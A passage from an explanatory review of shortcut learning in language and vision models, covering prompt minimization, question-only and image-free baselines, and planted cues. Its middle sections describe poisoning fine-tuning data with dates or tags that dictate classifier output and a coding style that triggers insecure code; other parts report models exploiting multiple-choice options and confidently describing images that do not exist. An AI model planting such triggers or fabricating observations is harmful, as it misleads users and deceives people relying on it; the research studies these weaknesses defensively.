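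Ddmin removed 73% of the notes on how one request in the example related to the next, but only 51% of the logical formulas, 46% of the constraint text and 43% of labels such as "P1". Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that models need the example's logical structure more than its prose. The minimized prompt they print omits even the description of the model's role and the instruction to follow the example. The rates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 26 points, and all come from one prompt, so other tasks may differ.

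They also tried each minimized prompt on the other five models. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Counting the other eight as 0% accurate lowers the average to 57%. Very short prompts transferred badly. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt of about 29 tokens averaged below 50% accuracy on the other models, and a 63-token prompt from Qwen2.5-32B worked on none of them. At the higher temperature, Qwen2.5-32B's minimized prompt had about 97 tokens and worked on all five, with 93.4% accuracy. The researchers infer that heavy compression adapts a prompt to one model's behavior.

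A prompt can shrink further if a model is allowed to reword it. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts, mostly open-ended questions, as briefly as possible. An evolutionary search over rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B reduced them to 4% of their original length, about five words for a typical 128-word prompt. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the same search reduced them only to 19%. Alfageeh and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size, but the two studies used very different standards for keeping the output the same.

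### When two free-text outputs count as the same

Requiring identical text is simple, but it counts harmless rewording as a change. It can also miss a real change, because a continuation may remain the most probable even after its probability drops sharply. Comparing logical formulas avoids the problem with rewording, but only works for outputs with a formal structure.

For questions with a known answer, the obvious check is whether the final answer is still correct after words are removed. A stricter check is two-way entailment, in which a separate model judges whether the responses to the full and shortened questions each imply the other. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) used both checks in *CAVEWOMAN*. One experiment deleted articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of function word from benchmark questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with supporting passages,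 GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 74.1%, but just 35.6% of its responses passed the two-way entailment test.

Entailment can be too strict for this purpose. In a separate experiment, Adeyemi and colleagues left the questions intact and told the models to answer tersely. One full response explained, with evidence from the passage, that a Harry Potter ride is a roller coaster. The terse response was "Yes." Both are correct, but "Yes" doesn't imply the explanation, so the pair fails. Across six models, 52% of the terse responses were correct but failed this way. The judge also wrongly rejected some pairs built to be equivalent, 2.9% at the mildest level of shortening and 50% when one text had only nouns and numbers.

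Juston and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through a language model's internal representations of them. Outputs from their shortened prompts scored about 0.89 against the originals, where 1 means identical. The terse and full responses in *CAVEWOMAN* averaged nearly as high, 0.858, on the same kind of measure, but more than half of those pairs failed the entailment test. A five-word prompt may produce an essay that is on the right topic but doesn't follow most of the original instructions, and this may lower its BERTScore only slightly.

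### Redundancy as an alternative explanation

A short sufficient prompt may simply reflect how language works. In information theory, the redundancy of a language is the difference between the maximum entropy it could have and its actual entropy:

$$R = H_{\max} - H$$

If every word were equally likely regardless of the others, $R$ would be zero and nobody could recover a missing word. In real text, the surrounding words narrow down the possibilities, so people understand headlines, telegrams and a learner's "I received parcel" despite the missing words. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, which goes back to Claude Shannon, to language models. It uses a small separate model to score each token's importance and deletes the lowest-scoring tokens. The table shows Llama-3-70B's accuracy in percent, using the scoring method that did best on sentiment and general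 questions.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment of a text | Commonsense questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 94.8 | 86.2 | 66.9 |
| 60% | 94.3 | 83.8 | 36.2 |
| 50% | 93.8 | 81.6 | 23.1 |

When given a random half of the tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini still classified 89% of texts correctly by sentiment, compared with about 96% for full texts. On mathematics, its accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. This difference may reflect redundancy, since a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so several times, while a mathematics problem usually gives each number once.

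Adeyemi and colleagues found a similar decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 solved 90.8% of the full problems and 82.8% of the problems without function words. Its accuracy fell to 41.5% when only nouns, verbs and numbers remained, and to 18.9% when the verbs were removed too. The model could therefore mostly do without function words, but it often needed verbs and the words that relate quantities to each other.

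The distance between words matters too. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much of the preceding text a language model needs to predict the next token. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next after a text $s$, the minimal context length is

$$\mathrm{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{Top}_1(s_{[-\ell:]}) = t,\ \Delta(s_{[-\ell:]}) \geq 0.2\}$$

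Here $s_{[-\ell:]}$ is the last $\ell$ tokens of the text, $\mathrm{Top}_1$ is the model's most probable next token, and $\Delta$ is that token's lead in probability over the runner-up. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on news, fiction, government reports and other documents. For 75% to 80% of sequences of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough. The retained text is an unbroken passage that reads normally, so its effect is harder to attribute to strange input than that of scattered pixels or words.

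This result covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it leaves out the hardest cases. Vakilian and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on the correct token. It is the amount of context the model needs before its probabilities for all possible next tokens come close to those from the full text. Under a loose standard of closeness, most predictions still needed only a short context, but under a strict one, the lengths needed were spread much more evenly and a larger share of predictions needed nearly the whole text.

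Relying on nearby text can also be harmful. If attending to the last few sentences works for most training examples, a model may favour them even when the answer lies further back. To counter this, Vakilian and colleagues detected cases where the full text substantially changed the model's probabilities, then boosted the tokens that the full text had made more likely. On questions about long stories, this raised Qwen2-7B's F1 score from 33.6 to 38.5, so the model had evidently been making too little use of the distant text.

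### Telling reconstruction from overinterpretation

A reader who fills in missing words should be only as sure of the answer as the plausible fillings allow. Let $x_S$ be the words that remain and $z$ a possible set of missing words. The remaining words then justify a confidence of

$$p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, z)$$

Removing "the" should barely change confidence, because nearly every plausible replacement leads to the same answer. Removing "Broncos" leaves a question that could be about either team, so confidence in Stanford should fall to 0.5 if the two are equally likely. The SQuAD model's confidence stayed around 0.9, which reconstruction can't explain.

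However, a model can meet this standard and still overinterpret. If "did" happened to appear with certain answers throughout a dataset, high confidence might be statistically justified even though the word makes no sense to a person as a question. So it matters whether people can answer from the reduced text. Feng and colleagues tested this, but Alfageeh and colleagues and Adeyemi and colleagues report no such test of their shortened prompts.

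Replacing the deleted word with a different one would show whether the model normally uses that word. If the SQuAD model answers "San Jose State" when the question names the Panthers, it relies on the team's name when there is one, and its only fault is being too confident when the name is missing. If it still answers "Stanford", it ignores the name even when the question includes it.

Transfer between models is a useful but weaker sign. A prompt that has kept its meaning should work on other capable models, and Gemma-2-9B's 90-token version of the logic prompt did, averaging 96.7% accuracy. But models can also rely on the same meaningless cue. The reduced SNLI hypotheses transferred well even though people found them much harder than the full ones.

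A model may also remember a benchmark's questions and answers from training. Raiyan and colleagues suspect this because accuracy on sentiment and general questions held up so well after random deletions. They acknowledge that ordinary redundancy, general knowledge and cues in the answer choices could also explain the result, and that telling these explanations apart would require newly written or altered questions.

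A GSM8K problem in *CAVEWOMAN* shows how altering a question could help detect memorization. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. An automatic compression program deleted the word "four", among others. A reader of the shortened problem could reasonably answer $26 or say that something is missing. A model that still answered $18 would probably be remembering the original.

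Language models can also point out that a question is incomplete, which the 2018 models couldn't do. When only nouns and numbers remained, GPT-4o got 5.7% of BoolQ questions right, although guessing yes or no would give about 50%. Adeyemi and colleagues count a response as wrong if their program can't find an answer in it, so most of the responses probably contained no clear yes or no. GPT-4o may have been asking for the rest of the question, which would be sensible, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish such replies from answers cut short by the experiment's 150-token limit.

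## Answering with the question or the image missing

A partial-input test gives a model only one component of a task, such as the answer choices without the question, or the question without its image. The experimenter removes the same component from every item before the model answers any of them. Unlike SIS and word-by-word reduction, the test involves no search that could encode the answer in the remaining input.

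The test works only over many items, because a model that picks the right one of four choices without seeing the question may just be lucky. Researchers therefore compare its average accuracy with the accuracy of random guessing.

Researchers test models with the question or the image missing in two ways. They can train a new model on the partial inputs, which shows whether the remaining part predicts the answer in that dataset. They can also give partial inputs to an existing model, which shows whether that model can answer from them. Neither method shows what a model relies on when it has the whole input.

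### Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines

In textual entailment, the task in SNLI, nobody can properly label a hypothesis without its premise. But in 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it correctly labeled about 67% of them on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Guessing would get about a third right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reported similar results the same year, with 69% on SNLI. The crowd workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses had habits that made the labels easier to predict. For instance, they used words like "nobody" more often in contradictions.

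Some questions about images can also be answered without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that answering "yes" to every VQA question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question. They built a new version of the dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers.

These baselines establish that the datasets contain spurious cues. Whether models trained on full inputs depend on those cues is less clear, and Srikanth and Rudinger gave their view in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. (NLI, natural language inference, is another name for entailment.)

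### Choices without a question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with the full question and with the choices alone, in each case once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The choices-only prompt stated that the question was missing and allowed the model to use "any strategy necessary".

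All the models scored well above chance when given only the answer choices. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the full question, but in only 15 with the choices alone. Making GPT-5 Mini reason longer also helped only slightly.

Balepur and colleagues argue that when a model answers correctly without seeing the question, this is not always a flaw in the dataset or the model, as researchers usually assume. A student with partial knowledge can also rule out false statements or work out what the question must have been. They read 180 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 on ARC and found five strategies. Four use skills that the questions are meant to test, or skills beyond those: recalling facts, eliminating false choices, noticing patterns and inferring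 the missing question. The fifth relies on shallow cues, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

In one trace, the choices were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and picked trees. Among the ARC traces that guessed a question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

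Answering correctly with part of the input missing can take real skill and still reveal a flaw in the test. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) prints an exam question that asks candidates to look at a scan of a head injury and pick the false statement about it. Four of the statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, typically from a torn artery. The fifth attributes the bleeding to torn veins, which is typical of a different injury. A doctor could spot the odd statement without the question or the scan, so the item doesn't test whether anyone can read a scan.

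The evidence that models usually work this way is weaker than the 83% suggests. If a model picked "trees" for some other reason and then made up a question to fit, that question would also tend to match the real one whenever "trees" was the right answer. In Balepur and colleagues' regression on ARC, traces that guessed a question were no more likely to succeed than traces that didn't. Only traces that guessed the right question were more likely to succeed, which we would expect even if the model chose its answer first. The model might also remember the question from training. None of the guesses matched a real question word for word, but the researchers say they can't rule out memorization.

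The argument also depends on the traces describing how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5 infer a model's choice from its trace, which it did correctly more than 90% of the time. They also planted oddities in 42 questions, such as a duplicate choice or the word "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. But a model that chose first and justified its choice afterwards would also pass the first check. Models also did nearly as well from the choices alone when they wrote no reasoning, so the strategies in the traces may not have produced the accuracy.

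An experiment on one item gives more direct evidence. The question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other objects belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. The researchers count this as a shallow cue, but the trace about trees also began with a search for the odd one out, so the line between a shallow cue and a legitimate pattern is hard to draw.

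Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) take a less charitable view in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Given only the answer options, every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning one, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Balepur and colleagues found only a small effect of reasoning, but they switched it on and off within each model. Raman and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in their training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

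Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with a version of "none of the above", which was the right answer a quarter of the time. The reasoning models' lead shrank from 12.6% to 5.3%. Part of that drop must be due to their overuse of the new option, which they chose 56% of the time, apparently because they often treated the question as a trick.

The same study also has evidence about models that do have the question. It compares a model's accuracy with the options, $A_{MC}$, with its accuracy when it has to produce the answer itself, $A_{FT}$. For $k$ options, the excess is

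$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

The excess is a model's accuracy with answer options minus the accuracy it would get by keeping the answers it gets right without options and guessing at random on the rest. With four options, a model that scores 90% with them and 60% without has an excess of 20 points, because guessing would raise the 60% to 70%. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, and nearly every model had a positive excess.

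Strict grading of the free answers may explain some of the gap, since an inexact number with too many digits was marked wrong. But the gap suggests that models use the options even when they have the question. This can be legitimate, since substituting each option into an equation is a sound way to solve it. However, the multiple-choice score overstates how well the model would do for a user who has no options to give it.

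### Medical questions without the image

One way to test a model that accepts images is to leave the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. In a separate test, models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time.

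The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is 75% accurate with images and guesses at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both scores before dividing the score without images by the score with them. The table does this for four sets of five-choice questions, where chance is 20%. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) come from Asadi and colleagues. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed require the image. The last row covers 140 questions from Polish specialist exams whose answers, according to Pokrywka and colleagues, depend mainly on the image.

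| Questions | Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Polish exams | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 54.3% | 74% | 64% |

So the correction matters, but a good deal of accuracy remains, even on questions that people chose because they seemed to need the image.

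When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong choices with choices from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, exactly chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the new choices were easy to rule out. GPT-5's above-chance accuracy without the image must therefore have depended on the original set of choices. Exam writers pick wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can hint at what the right one is. GPT-5 might also have remembered the original set, and replacing the choices would disrupt that just as much.

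Pokrywka and colleagues looked for memorization by asking models to pick out an exam question's original wording among paraphrases. They found little sign of it, but they tested only one model from each family. The OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4-nano, not GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best scores and answered 42.9% of the text-only exam questions correctly when given only the answer choices.

The effect of removing images also varies a lot between tests. GPT-5 lost 13 points on the full set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases but under 4 on a similar set from *JAMA*. On the benchmark in *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered the accuracy of all five models by roughly 25%. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found one reason for this in *JMed48k*, where they removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. Commercial models lost only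 5.7 points on questions for physicians, but 39.8 on those for public health nurses. The physicians' questions usually describe the patient in words, while the nurses' questions mostly involve charts and tables whose contents the text doesn't repeat.

Xun and colleagues also recorded the results for each question, because an average can hide changes in both directions. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, got 8.3% of the questions right only with the image and another 8.0% right only without it, so its accuracy was just 0.3 points higher with the image.

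Training on partial inputs gives the clearest evidence about a dataset. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on more than half a million of the benchmark's questions, an advantage the radiologists didn't have. The result is therefore little evidence of how other models answer, but it shows that the wording and choices in ReXVQA predict the answers very well.

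Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of each benchmark. The method also discards many sound questions, because if three models guessed independently among five choices, at least one would be right on 49% of questions ($1 - 0.8^3$), even if the text held no clue. Questions whose text points to a wrong answer are more likely to remain. This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, which is worse than guessing.

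### Scores that reflect neither skill nor clues

Some partial-input scores come from the balance of right answers or from a model's tendency to guess. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that did receive them. It got 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the right answer was always yes, and it answered yes to nearly every question about whether a finding was present. Its balanced accuracy on such questions, the average of its accuracy on X-rays with the finding and on those without, was 49.4%, while giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

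Low scores without the image can mislead too. GPT-4o got 3.4% of the 175 journal questions right without the image, far below chance, because it frequently refused to answer. Refusing was sensible, but we can't infer from it how GPT-4o uses images when it has them.

GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that models have two modes of answering, though the instruction may just have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Either way, a baseline in which the model is told that the image is missing may underestimate how much it can get from the text. Pokrywka and colleagues did not tell models about the missing image for this reason.

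### Changing the image instead of removing it

A model that is highly accurate without images may still use them when it has them, because either the text or the image may be enough on its own, as in the ruler-or-border classifier. To find out what the model relies on, researchers have to change the evidence while keeping the input complete.

Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's X-ray, with either the same answer to the question or the opposite one. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B had declined every question about whether a finding was present, which made it look fully dependent on the image. But Gemma changed only 54% of the answers it had originally got right when the new X-ray had the opposite answer, compared with 22% when it had the same answer. The difference suggests that Gemma responds to the finding, though not reliably. It may be misreading many of the new X-rays rather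 than ignoring them. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists got 86% and 82% right, while the systems got 50% to 73%.

A swap changes everything about the patient, not only the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to paint over the lesion, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image to distinguish responses to the missing lesion from responses to editing. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

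When given a plain grey image, none of the models reported a lesion in any of 183 cases, and each asked for a better image. They would have passed a partial-input test, even though they reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the 219 images from which the researchers had erased it. The grey-image result is much better than the one in *Mirage*, but that may not mean the newer models have improved, because Gurram and colleagues' instructions explicitly allowed them to ask for a better image.

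Specialists who didn't know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they reviewed. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Some questions asked only whether there was any abnormality, so "yes" could be correct for another reason. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 54% of erased images. They may have been responding to the surrounding tissue, an instrument in the picture, remnants of the lesion or traces of the edit.

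## Single words and sentence patterns that decide a language model's output

A small cue can determine a language model's answer even when the rest of the input is present and supports a different answer. Researchers have demonstrated this by planting words in training data, and have looked for similar cues that models learned from ordinary text.

### Six kinds of misleading cue

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a test called Shortcut Suite from cues that had misled earlier models. The task is textual entailment, as in SNLI. Three of the cues can lead a model to answer "yes" because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The others add or restyle text without changing the right answer. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it answered without examples or written reasoning.

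| Cue | Example | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", so "The actor encouraged the lawyer" | 100% |
| Shared run of words | "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists", so "The senators contacted the artists" | 73.5% |
| Shared clause | "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", so "The student waited" | 80.0% |
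| Negation | Hypothesis ends with "and green is not red" | 54.3% |
| Position | Premise padded with "red is red", repeated | 67.4% |
| Style | Premise rewritten in biblical English | 70.0% |

The first three figures cover only pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. The baseline for the other three is 85.6%, measured on the same kind of pairs without the cue. Weaker models did far worse. LLaMA2-Chat-13B got 95.9% of the shared-clause pairs right when the hypothesis followed and 0.8% when it didn't, so it answered "yes" almost regardless of the sentence.

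GPT-4's score fell most when the added text contained negation, which fits the long-standing tendency of models trained on entailment data to treat negative words as signs of contradiction. But some of the drop may occur because the added text is odd. A person might also hesitate over whether a premise about the Old Testament supports a claim about colours. Padding without any negation lowered the score by 18 points.

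### Words planted in fine-tuning data

It is hard to know how often a natural cue appeared in training and what else appeared with it. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) controlled both by planting the cue themselves. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training examples of one class, then fine-tuned language models as classifiers on those data. Most of the models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters.

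They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096, a rank of 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

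In one experiment, researchers inserted a date, such as 2078-07-19, into every training review in one class of IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The rank was 64. They then inserted a date into each of the 25,000 test reviews and counted the predictions.

| Training data | Classified as class 0 | Classified as class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
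| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One date therefore determined about 98% of the predictions, regardless of what the review said about the film. The conditions favoured this cue as much as possible, because a model could classify every training example correctly just by checking for a date.

The researchers also planted cues in only 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples in one class. For these tests, they report the model's accuracy on a test set with the cue in the same class minus its accuracy on a clean test set. This difference measures how much the cue helps when it points to the right answer, although the researchers call it "accuracy degradation".

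The size of the gap depends on how much room the cue has to help. Let $q$ be the share of the marked class that contains the cue, $K$ the number of classes, and $a$ the model's accuracy on that class without the cue. If the cue always produces the right answer, accuracy averaged over the classes rises by

$$G = \frac{q(1-a)}{K}$$

With half of one IMDB class marked, $G$ can't exceed 25 points. The smallest model had a gap of 20 points at rank 1 when the planted dates equalled 10% of each marked review's length. By this formula, it recognized at most a fifth of that class without the dates. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices, the limit is 10 points. Several models reached it, so they must almost never have chosen the marked answer unless the cue was present. Llama-3-8B may have used the dates even though its gap on IMDB was only about 1 point, because it may have already recognized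 96% of the class without them and had little room to improve.

### How much the rank matters

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026), a Brown University honors thesis by the paper's first author, Mateos Salles, contains the expanded results. The table gives the gap in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB, with half of the examples in one class marked.

| Planted text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
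|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names, 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on a single planted token but reduces reliance on heavy marking. The results for one date don't fit the first part of this rule, as the thesis acknowledges. The second part also has exceptions, such as a heavily marked 3-billion-parameter model whose gap on CommonsenseQA rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to almost 10 at rank 16.

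Some of the apparent benefit of a high rank may come from learning the ordinary task faster. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 30,000 steps instead of 500, its gap at rank 1 fell from 20 points to 5.3, close to the 4.3 at rank 64. They correctly stress that longer training didn't remove the effect, but it did remove most of the difference between ranks.

*Poison with Style* (2026) also provides evidence on rank. The planted cue is a coding style, and the model learns to produce insecure code when that style appears. For one type of security flaw, the share of insecure outputs rose from 53.5% to 64.3% as the rank went from 4 to 32.

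These effects don't require LoRA. The thesis reports gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points on IMDB after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so the title *LoRA Users Beware* is too narrow. Large models can be affected too, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12 points with heavy marking.

Rewriting the training data is a partial defense, according to a companion paper, *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*. In one test, having a language model paraphrase the texts before fine-tuning cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing usually removed stray markup but often kept names and dates, which look like part of the content. In eight setups where more than three quarters of the planted words survived, manipulation still succeeded for 62% to 85% of predictions.

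### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A cue can also be grammatical. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions of this form are mostly about geography in the training data, a model may learn to use the form as a cue that the subject is geography.

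To control what the models learned, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, each linking two names, such as Paris and France. There were 17 types of fact, including country, capital and genre, and each type had its own template, worded vaguely so that it wouldn't reveal the type. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, then varied the sentences. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's accuracy with the template it had learned for each type of fact, and with one borrowed from another type. The examples in the table are for countries.

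| Version | Example | Own template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
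| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with antonyms keeps the grammar and is supposed to reverse the meaning, yet accuracy was the same as with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that syntax can override meaning. However, the antonym sentence in the table is a double negative. Lacking a detachment means having a connection, so the original answer is still reasonable.

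Random words are a cleaner test because they keep the grammar and destroy the meaning. The six models mostly failed this test, with accuracy between 0.07 and 0.28 when random words were put in the learned template. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical. The template seems to have little effect unless the words around it are fairly normal.

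The drop with a borrowed template is large, but the experiment's design makes some of it inevitable. In one test, the expected answer for Catalonia was Spain, but the sentence used the template for what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province". Nothing else in the sentence indicated which fact was wanted, and training had taught the model to infer it from the template. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn to link a grammatical pattern with a subject, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern would override a question that clearly names a different subject.

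For released models, the researchers took templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. They couldn't control which templates went with which subjects, so for each item they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't. After they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of short posts was 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36.

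This sorting would produce a gap in any model that is sensitive to wording, whether or not it links templates with subjects. A model will probably do better on a near-copy of a question it answered correctly than on a near-copy of one it got wrong. Some of the samples also look tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's scores with familiar templates on the sentiment task are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also didn't test reasoning models.

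Researchers showed GPT-4o-mini a cheerful post on art and computer games and asked, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" The model replied that the attitude was positive. People rarely ask which sentiment a text doesn't have, and the model answered the more usual question of what the attitude is.

### Drug use that isn't in the clinical note

In medicine, a language model that relies on a familiar association can put a false statement into a patient's record. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read the social history in hospital notes and report whether the patient had current, past or no documented drug use. They measured the false positive rate, the share of notes without documented drug use for which a model reported drug use.

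The table gives this rate for notes that record alcohol use and notes that don't.

| Model and method | Alcohol use recorded | No alcohol use recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Same, with three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Same, with a warning not to assume | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on such notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |
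| Qwen-72B, with worked examples | 62.8% | 46.9% |

Smoking had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-70B, at 61.1% against 29.8%. It had none on Qwen-72B, whose rate was about 53% either way.

The task was to report what the note contains, and a mention of drinking isn't evidence that the note records drug use. A model estimating whether a patient uses drugs could sensibly take drinking into account, because alcohol and drug use go together in many populations. But a doctor who reads "current drug use" in the extracted record can't tell that the model inferred it from a mention of wine.

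To check whether the mentions of alcohol caused the errors, the researchers deleted them. Llama-3.1-70B's false positive rate on the notes with alcohol use fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. That is only 11 points of the 37-point difference between notes with and without alcohol use, so the rest must come from something else in those notes, perhaps references to smoking or other details that tend to accompany drinking. The rate also varied by sex among notes that recorded alcohol use, at 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women, but it was about 29% for both in notes without alcohol use.

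Step-by-step reasoning and warnings made the model much less likely to report drug use wrongly, but they helped more with notes that didn't mention drinking. With reasoning, a false report was five times as likely when the note recorded alcohol use, up from a little over twice as likely without reasoning. Sakib and colleagues attribute the association between alcohol and drug use to the models' training text, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

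Language models that grade other models' answers have sometimes accepted responses with no content because the responses looked like the beginning of a good answer.

### Why training favours simple cues

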